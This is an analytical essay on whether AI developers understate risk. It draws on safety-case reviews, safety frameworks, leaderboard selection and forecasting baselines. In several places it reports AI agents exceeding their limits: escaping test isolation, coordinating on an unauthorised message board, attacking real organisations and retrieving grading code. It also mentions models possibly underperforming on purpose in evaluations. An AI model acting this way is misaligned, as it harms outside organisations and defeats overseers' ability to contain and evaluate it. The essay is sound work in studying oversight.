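A developer can also mislead with a true result by running a test many times and publishing only the best outcome. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) finds that such selection doesn't always harm the person judging the evidence and can help them.

Suppose a developer runs a test ten times, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. The best result will be too favourable by 1.54 standard deviations on average, as with the lowest of ten honest risk estimates. A regulator that knows there were ten runs can subtract that average error. The corrected result is more accurate than a single run chosen at random, with a standard deviation 0.59 times as large. This is because extreme results are rare under a bell curve, so the best of ten usually falls within a narrow range.

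With other kinds of error, selecting the best result makes the evidence worse. If errors follow an exponential distribution, which produces large favourable flukes more often, the best of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 1.24, compared with 1 for a single random run, so the single run would have been better evidence. Di Tillio and colleagues apply the same mathematics to auctions and find that, with some patterns of error, winning bids become less informative as more bidders join.

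The benefit also depends on the regulator knowing how many times the developer ran the test. If it believes the developer ran the test once, its estimate will be off by the full 1.54 standard deviations. Publishing all ten results would be better in any case, because with bell-curve errors the standard deviation of their average is only 0.32 times that of a single result.

An experiment based on an earlier version of this theory, *Persuasion Bias in Science*, had one player choose a sample and another decide whether to approve. The first player always gained from being able to manipulate the sample. The second also gained if they leaned towards approval or were roughly neutral, but lost if they leaned against it. Readers of a safety case are supposed to presume that the system is unsafe, which puts them in the group that lost.

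### Attacking a method that everyone uses

A developer has little reason to attack a rival's method if its own safety case relies on the same method. Suppose two developers use a standard test, and one discovers that the test misses a dangerous ability in both their systems. Under threshold approval, that developer could lose its own licence by exposing the flaw. If both developers have been approved, or expect to be, both prefer the regulator's wrong decision to the right one, so Milgrom and Roberts's condition fails.

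When only one licence is available, the losing developer has less to protect and may expose the flaw to stop the winner, which is another point in favour of ranked approval. But the loser may plan to apply again, or may already sell other models that it defended with the same test. A company that uses a different method, or an outside group with nothing to sell, has less to lose by exposing the flaw.

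Rivals are therefore more likely to correct errors peculiar to one developer than errors that developers share. Correcting the individual errors would still help in a ranking, because they cause the optimizer's curse, but the shared errors would remain.

Rivals may also exaggerate each other's risks, so the regulator has to check their criticism as carefully as their safety cases. If it can't, developers may compete by making their own systems look safer and their rivals' look more dangerous.

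### Which claims would rivalry correct?

Suppose a developer claims that its released model refuses 95% of requests in a public set of cyberattack tests. Rivals can buy access to the model, run the same tests and publish any discrepancy with enough detail for others to reproduce it. A rival whose own model does well has a commercial reason to do this, and the developer risks embarrassment if it overstates the result. Competition should therefore keep a claim like this fairly accurate, as long as the developer can't give testers a different version from the one it sells.

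Now suppose the same developer claims that its model has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. That figure depends on confidential safeguards and on judgements that nobody can rerun. A rival that thinks the figure is too low can't prove it, and if regulators or customers compare figures, the rival's easiest response is to find reasons for a lower one of its own. Competition then makes the estimates more optimistic, and adding competitors worsens the problem.

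Most safety cases contain both test results and an overall risk estimate. Competition could make the test results more accurate while the risk estimate stayed too low, because developers could use more optimistic assumptions to derive the estimate from the results. Canada's cancer-drug panels corrected assumptions of this kind without help from rival companies.

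## Do AI developers understate risk to win approval or trust?

Outsiders who check AI developers' safety arguments have often found them too weak to support their conclusions, and most of the specific errors on record made the developer or its models look safer. Showing that developers made those errors to win approval or trust is much harder. Some developers have also treated a model as dangerous before anyone had shown that it was.

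A direct test would need comparable numerical estimates and a record of what happened afterwards, as researchers had for German bank loans. AI developers publish hardly any such estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 companies' frameworks and found that none gave probability or severity scores for the risks it had modelled. The claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) use words such as "low" and "very unlikely". If one company means 1 in 20 by "very unlikely" and another means 1 in 10,000, their estimates look the same but differ by a factor of 500.

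The catastrophes these documents describe also haven't happened, so there are no outcomes to compare with the developers' risk estimates, and a few years without a catastrophe is too short a time to tell a small risk from a much smaller one. Reviewers can still check whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion, and they can compare what developers had assumed about lesser failures with several incidents in 2026.

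### A review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert. It then used tests to argue that Gemini did not have both.

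*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months looking for flaws in that safety case. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, which is Leveson's remedy for confirmation bias.

The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose. It also hadn't defined "severe harm" or explained whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The safety case had no clear expiry date, even though it relied on Gemini lacking some abilities that DeepMind was probably working on because they make AI products more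 useful.

DeepMind argued that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight already prevents all but the most skilled humans from doing so. The reviewers found two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks.

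CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both events were accidents, while DeepMind's case is about deliberate harm. However, a scheming model with the same access could cause a similar failure and let people believe it was a mistake.

These gaps mean that DeepMind had not proved its conclusion, though it could still be right. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on Gemini's release or had published it as research, and the reviewers judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision. They believe the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They also found DeepMind's argument more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, which is partly why they found so much to criticise.

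In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished system because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aerospace engineers also test their aircraft, but their safety cases begin with design decisions made years earlier. A developer that starts its argument only when the model is ready for release has more to lose from finding a problem and fewer easy ways to fix it.

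### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review its risk reports since the summer 2025 pilot (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In two reviews in early 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but found parts of the reasoning weak.

The clearest example is Anthropic's claim in February 2026 that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Claude Opus 4.6 had become too good for most of the relevant tests to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that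 the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey would have given the same unanimous result whether all 16 employees put the chance at 30% or at 1 in 1,000.

Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR, which had only summaries of the conversations, saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. But following up only with people who gave alarming answers biases a survey even if the conversations are neutral, because misunderstandings that made the model look safer go uncorrected.

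METR called the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. In a review of Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use. A regulator deciding before release would not have had evidence from public use.

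Anthropic had the power to veto METR's review of the February report. It had the same power over a later, lighter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied entirely on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic removed nothing from either review. But a developer with a veto could block the harshest reviews, and reviewers who know this may soften their criticism, so the public can't assume that published reviews are typical of what reviewers think.

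### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The most suggestive evidence that developers understate risk comes from two versions of one Anthropic report. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has made AI progress about twice as fast. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

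The public wording matched the central estimate but left out the doubt where it mattered. A company that wanted to stay under a limit without lying would write much the same thing, but so would one that was simply summarising, and Anthropic did give METR the fuller version.

METR published its own findings in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public can't check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

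Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving her own opinion. She also notes that Anthropic had just told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Some of the change since August may reflect real progress, but a company also has different incentives when writing a share prospectus than when writing a safety report. Investors can sue it for leaving out an important risk, so it has reason to mention every risk it can think of.

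Anthropic's estimate has at least once been higher than an outsider's. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's published estimate in September was at least 1.5 times.

### Twelve safety frameworks

A developer can also avoid crossing a threshold by moving it or by never stating it clearly. Stelling and colleagues describe the case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. The timing looks bad, but we can't tell from it why xAI removed them.

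Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores are low partly because the criteria hold a young industry to the standards of older ones, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, as OpenAI's clause on its rivals does, and the researchers warn that this could let the whole industry's standards slip.

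The scores measure what companies promise on paper, so a careless company that promises a lot can outscore a careful one that writes little. This ranking places Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21% and 20%, but a rival ranking, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, which did the scoring, had also helped write the framework that came third, by the Emirati company G42. Low scores are therefore poor evidence that companies understate risk, but the vague promises behind them would make understatement hard to catch.

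### Containment and the incidents of 2026

Developers test dangerous abilities in closed environments, assuming the model can't get out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI, five agents had also run commands on its own research computers and retrieved private code for grading the test.

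The attack led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

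Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic came across these while gathering material for METR, and then found the fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In October it reported further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and called their impact minimal.

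Anthropic's August report argued that catastrophic harm from kinds of misbehaviour the company already knew about was likely to be mitigated, partly because its monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice such behaviour, since it overlooked the open internet connection in a partner's test environment until the trouble at OpenAI. The objection is fair, but Anthropic may watch its internal systems more closely than it watched that environment.

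In the same report, Anthropic corrected some of its earlier optimism. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to block dangerous requests. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's arguments implied the misalignment risk was still very low, and that it chose the higher rating out of caution.

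Anthropic had been more accurate about its models than about the environment they operated in. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which had no product to get approved, made a similar misjudgement when it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Commercial pressure can't easily explain why the institute underestimated the danger, and some of the developers' mistakes about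 containment were probably honest too. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had put a probability on such failures, so nobody can work out how far they had underestimated them.

### The best of 27 versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, directly measured how developers can gain by choosing which results to show, though it concerns popularity and not safety. The website Chatbot Arena publishes a ranking of AI models based on users' votes for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The study found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

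To see how much luck affected the scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 17 points apart. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score will be about 20 points too high on average, an advantage unavailable to a company that can test only one version. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that the developer chooses the version with the best score and the public sees only that one.

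The site's operators replied that companies' versions differ in quality, so the one with the best score is often one that people prefer. They are right, and the 20 points in the example would overstate the effect of luck if some versions were clearly better than the rest. But companies may not release the version that voters preferred. Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental model tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released ranked far lower when the site tested it.

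After the Llama 4 affair, the operators tightened their rules, and they later agreed to change how often the site shows each model. But they kept private testing and declined to publish scores for unreleased versions, arguing that the public couldn't try those models. A developer could likewise run a safety test on several nearly finished versions, release the one with the best score, and leave the number of versions it tried out of the system card.

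### The cost of candour

A developer's warnings about danger can also be used against it in court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit gives companies' lawyers a reason to discourage such warnings, whatever the court decides.

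California's own lawsuit against OpenAI, filed four days later, creates a better incentive than the nonprofits' argument, which developers can guard against by being less frank. The state's suit concerns the harm done to Hugging Face and the safeguards that should have prevented it, so developers can reduce their exposure to similar suits by being more careful.

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers say more than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Because the complaint is about hypocrisy, Anthropic could answer it by slowing down or by warning less, and warning less would be much easier.

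A developer that searches for its own failures runs a similar risk. Anthropic found all four cases of unauthorised access by searching its own records, and a developer that never looked would have had less to report. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclosed would punish the one that searched hardest. Barrett and colleagues worry that their criticism of DeepMind's published safety case could discourage other developers from publishing theirs.

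Candour can also earn trust, at least from readers who study the details. Mowshowitz objected to many of Anthropic's arguments but ended up with a slightly better opinion of the company. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and was surprised that Anthropic admitted to all of them.

### Have developers overstated the danger?

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. It hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could no longer rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, while stating it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Safeguards cost money and annoy customers whose harmless requests they block, so a developer that simply wanted to understate every risk probably wouldn't have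 made these decisions.

Strong safeguards make a developer's argument easier in one way, because the developer has to show only that the safeguards work, not that its model is harmless. Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap suggests that a developer can also be too optimistic about whether its safeguards work.

Some critics think developers exaggerate the danger for commercial reasons. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat talk of all-powerful AI as part of the industry's hype. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. A warning that a model could help with a cyberattack does advertise the model's capabilities, and strict rules can be harder on small companies than on large ones.

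A company might exaggerate what its model could do in the wrong hands, to impress customers and investors, while understating the risk that remains after its safeguards, to satisfy regulators. Even if critics are right that companies exaggerate their models' dangers, a regulator that compared safety cases by the remaining risk would still have to worry about understatement.

At least one early warning has a known outcome. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The fear seems to have been exaggerated for that model. However, OpenAI had presented the delay partly as an experiment in responsible publication, and smaller versions were available in the meantime.

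For biology, the best evidence that developers may have been too worried comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks similar to the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. Half could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5% of the group with AI and 7% of the group without it completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

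That means only about four people succeeded with AI and five without it, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. That range is consistent with a model that doesn't help at all or one that more than doubles a novice's chances. Anthropic and OpenAI had said in 2025 that they were unsure which was true of their models, and the trial does little to resolve that uncertainty. It also can't settle the question for the much more capable models that developers have released since.

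## Can an independent baseline remove the advantage of optimism?

An independent baseline can make optimism less rewarding, but only if somebody other than the applicant chooses the baseline and decides how much to trust the applicant's evidence. The baseline is a risk estimate made without the applicant's input, usually based on how similar systems turned out. A regulator often can't tell whether a particular developer has been optimistic, but it may know how optimistic such developers tend to be. The British government has used baselines for about twenty years to correct cost forecasts for roads and railways, and some project promoters have found ways round them.

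### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member privately estimated how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had needed. He said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. He also thought this team had slightly fewer resources than average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

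Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, uses this story to introduce two ways of forecasting. The team first took an "inside view", working from the details of its own plan. The expert's second answer took an "outside view", working from what had happened to similar teams. He had known about those teams but hadn't used them for his first estimate. In 1979, Kahneman and Amos Tversky had recommended moving a forecaster's best guess towards the average of comparable cases and widening its margin of error.

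Flyvbjerg turned this advice into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster first finds a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes can be used to forecast it. For construction projects, 20 to 30 cases are enough to start with. The forecaster then works out the distribution of outcomes, such as what share of projects went more than 50% over budget, and finally places the new project in that distribution and adjusts its estimate.

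In 2003 the UK Treasury told departments to correct for optimism in this way, and in 2004 the Department for Transport adopted percentages that Flyvbjerg had calculated. Promoters had to add these "uplifts" to their cost forecasts. The uplift depends on the type of project and on how sure the government wants to be of staying within budget. The table compares the 2004 uplifts with the overruns in the UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which drew on many more projects.

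| Type of project | Projects, 2004 | Uplift for a 50% chance | Uplift for an 80% chance | Projects, 2020 | Uplift for a 50% chance | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% |

Under the 2004 figures, the promoters of a £300 million metro line who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget would have had to ask for £471 million. (Flyvbjerg's own example gives £504 million, but that is the result of the 68% uplift for a 90% chance.)

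The uplift that gives a railway an even chance of staying within budget fell by half when the reference class grew from 46 projects to 355. A baseline drawn from a few dozen cases can therefore be badly wrong, even in an industry with a long record. The larger class was also mostly foreign, with only 18 British railways.

### How Edinburgh's tram promoters reduced their uplift

The first recorded use of the uplifts was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed a planned tram line in Edinburgh for the Scottish Parliament. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism. Arup applied the 57% uplift and got £400 million, £80 million more than the promoter's total. Arup considered the promoter's reasons for a lower uplift weak.

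*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes how the promoter nevertheless reduced its allowance for the tram project as a whole. In 2005 the promoter classed the tram as a "standard" civil engineering project, although the data for that class came from only three projects, all roads. This lowered the starting uplift from 66% to 44%. The promoter then cut it to 24%, citing progress in managing 237 identified risks. In 2006 it dropped the uplift altogether and relied on its own risk analysis. By late 2007, that analysis put the contingency needed for 90% certainty at 15%, whereas the government's data for railways implied 68%.

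The tram's cost overran by 52% in real terms. Flyvbjerg devised the uplifts, so he was not a neutral judge of a project that avoided them, but the overrun was well within the range predicted from his rail data. The promoter hadn't hidden what it was doing. The Scottish government's transport agency, which was helping to fund the tram, called an earlier allowance of 12% optimistic but agreed that the project could do without an uplift. Flyvbjerg and Budzier also found that other projects of the time treated risk in much the same way.

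Each step lowered the estimate for a reason that sounded sensible. An AI developer that chose its own reference class could similarly compare a new autonomous agent with older chatbots, then lower its risk estimate further for safeguards that nobody had tested in use.

### Has reference class forecasting worked?

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) provides the most favourable evidence. A study for the Treasury had found that large British public projects before the reform cost on average 38% more than forecast. Park looked at 39 British transport projects approved after 2003 and found an average overrun of 5%. The government had aimed for a 50% chance of keeping each project within budget, and 62% stayed within it. In the United States, where agencies didn't use the method and aimed for a 70% chance, only 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget.

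The comparison with the earlier British projects exaggerates the improvement. The Treasury's study covered many kinds of public project, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads, which tend to overrun less than railways or bridges. Park also measured overruns against budgets that included contingency allowances, and a bigger allowance makes a budget harder to exceed even if forecasting has not improved. Park's study left out cancelled projects and cost increases before the design was complete.

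The forecasts for individual projects were still poor. One British project came in 58% under budget and another went 176% over. The standard deviation was 40 percentage points, compared with 27 in the United States. The uplifts seem to have made the average budget more realistic without helping the government tell which projects would go wrong.

The UK government's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* also reports that railway cost estimates were reasonably accurate once they included uplifts and contingencies, with costs rising by only 7% on average between stages. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method and found generally positive but mixed results. A study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to adopt the method because existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. Another study of 57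 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some good dams as well as some bad ones, with no overall economic gain. A regulator that marked up every AI developer's risk estimate could likewise reject systems that were safe enough.

Themsen (2019), in *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, followed a Danish public project worth 23.6 billion kroner that failed to meet its objectives even though its planners had used reference class forecasting. Themsen argues that the method can't produce an unbiased estimate when the people and organisations involved all push the figures in their own direction. One project can't show that the method fails on average, but the argument fits what happened in Edinburgh.

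Flyvbjerg himself thought the method had little potential where promoters understated costs on purpose, because they wouldn't want accurate forecasts. But Kahneman told Park it should work against deliberate understatement too, as long as independent agencies carried out the check. The two views are compatible. A promoter that wants to win has no reason to apply the method honestly, so a government that wants honest results has to apply it instead.

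### The same uplift for everyone

A uniform uplift makes budgets more realistic but, as Eliasson and Fosgerau point out, it doesn't change which applicant wins. Suppose a regulator finds that AI developers typically understate their risk by a factor of ten. It corrects three estimates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000. The third developer still comes first. The correction is useful only if the regulator also has a fixed limit on risk, because it may then find that all three systems exceed it.

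Applying different uplifts to different classes can change how projects rank. Suppose a railway and a road would bring equal benefits, and their promoters forecast costs of £200 million and £220 million. The 2004 uplifts for an even chance of overrun add 40% to the railway and 15% to the road. The adjusted forecasts are £280 million and £253 million, so the road becomes the better choice. This improves decisions only if the government knows how biased each class is. It also gives promoters a reason to get their project into a class with a lower uplift, as the Edinburgh promoter did.

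### Weighing a claim against the baseline

A regulator can do more about the ranking if it corrects each estimate according to how good its evidence is. This is shrinkage, which Smith and Winkler proposed as the remedy for the optimizer's curse, and it puts Kahneman and Tversky's advice into a formula:

weight = baseline variance / (baseline variance + error variance)

adjusted figure = weight × applicant's figure + (1 − weight) × baseline

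The baseline variance measures how much the true risk varies among systems in the reference class. The error variance measures how far estimates like the applicant's typically fall from the true risk. Each is the square of a standard deviation. For very small risks, the calculation works best in powers of ten, so that 1 in 1,000 counts as 3 and 1 in 100,000 counts as 5.

Suppose the baseline is a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, give or take one power of ten, and a developer claims 1 in 100,000. If the claim is also accurate to within about one power of ten, its weight is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The adjusted figure on the log scale is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4, which is a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the claim's typical error is twice as large, its error variance is four times as large, so its weight falls to 0.2 and the adjusted figure is 3.4, or about 1 in 2,500.

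| Typical error of the claim | Weight on the claim | Adjusted figure | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a power of ten | 0.8 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| One power of ten | 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Two powers of ten | 0.2 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 300 |

The adjusted figure is a middle value, so the true risk is as likely to be above it as below it. The expected risk, in the last column, is the average over all the possibilities, and it is higher because the largest risks contribute most to the average. If a system's risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the middle value on this scale is 1 in 10,000, but the average is about 1 in 2,000. A regulator should compare the average with its limit, because the average determines how many catastrophes to expect from many such systems.

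Shrinkage can also reverse a ranking. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by almost 20 coins either way, and the highest of them is 60. Each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

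Suppose one AI developer claims a risk of 1 in 50,000 after thorough testing, with a typical error of half a power of ten. Another claims 1 in 200,000 after hardly any testing, with a typical error of two powers of ten. Against the same baseline of 1 in 1,000, the first developer's adjusted figure is about 1 in 23,000 and the second's is about 1 in 2,900. The well-tested system now looks about eight times safer, even though its stated risk was four times higher. A developer with a low estimate can also improve its position by testing more thoroughly, which a ranking by stated risk does not reward.

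Developers of unusually dangerous systems have the opposite incentive, to provide poor evidence. If a developer's honest estimate is 1 in 100 and the baseline is 1 in 1,000, shrinking the estimate towards the baseline lowers it, and lowers it more if the evidence is poor. A regulator could avoid rewarding poor evidence in this way by never adjusting a stated risk downwards.

The regulator also needs to know how large the applicant's errors are, and it can't rely on the applicant's own margin of error. It could commission several independent assessments of one system and see how far they differ, but it would miss any error that all the assessors shared.

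### Exaggerating to offset the correction

An applicant who knows the weight can work out how much to exaggerate. In the example with a weight of 0.5, a developer that honestly estimates its risk at 1 in 100,000 ends up with an adjusted figure of 1 in 10,000. If it claims 1 in 10 million instead, its adjusted figure is 1 in 100,000. The necessary claim is:

claim = baseline + (target − baseline) / weight

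Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies that warn of the same problem with uplifts, because a sponsor that expects the government to raise its estimate can start with a lower one. If most applicants do this and the regulator responds by giving all claims less weight, honest applicants lose more than before.

A low weight at least makes exaggeration easier to notice. With a weight of 0.2, the developer would have to claim a risk of 1 in 10 trillion to bring the final estimate down to 1 in 100,000. Even the claim of 1 in 10 million ought to raise suspicion. If the baseline and the error both have a standard deviation of one power of ten, an honest estimate would be that low in only about one case in 400. The regulator should then conclude that the claim is less accurate than it had assumed, and reduce its weight. An applicant could still exaggerate moderately without being noticed, because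 honest estimates often differ from the baseline by one or two powers of ten.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A very low figure can also come from a sound calculation based on a mistaken assumption. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. More careful arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake, because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, but it contributed a great deal.

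In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg propose a way to allow for such mistakes. They were interested in arguments that put the chance of a disaster extremely low, such as the physicists' case that the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth. The risk has two parts, depending on whether the argument is sound:

risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

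Suppose a safety case puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000, and there is a 5% chance that its argument contains a serious flaw. If it does, the regulator has only the baseline to rely on, say 1 in 1,000, though the flaw doesn't itself make the system dangerous. The total risk is then 0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 17,000. More than four fifths of that comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

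If the developer lowers its claim to 1 in 10 million, the total falls only to about 1 in 20,000. It can't go lower unless the developer makes a flaw less likely, for instance by letting outsiders attack the argument. The developer therefore gains almost nothing from extreme claims, whereas with a fixed shrinkage weight every exaggeration still helps. A realistic figure for the chance of a flaw is hard to find, since a developer would prefer a small one.

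### A floor under banks' models

Bank regulators chose a simpler rule. After evidence emerged that banks' own models understated risk, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed in 2017 on an "output floor". A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, can't fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard formula gives.

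Suppose the standard formula requires €100 million of capital. A bank whose models give €80 million holds €80 million. If its models give €50 million, it must hold the floor of €72.5 million, and lowering the estimate to €40 million would save it nothing. But a bank whose estimate is above the floor still keeps the full benefit of lowering it until it reaches €72.5 million. A bank with loans so safe that its estimate falls below the floor has no reason to measure their risk well, and may even prefer riskier loans that earn more for the same capital.

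The floor is also weaker because it applies to the bank as a whole. A floor on only the German loans that looked safest would have raised the capital required for them from €1.9 to €5.8 per €100 lent, under a standard risk weight of 100%. That is close to the amount justified by the actual default rate. But if the models produce high enough capital requirements for a bank's riskier loans, the total can stay above the floor, and the understatement on the safer-looking loans is not corrected.

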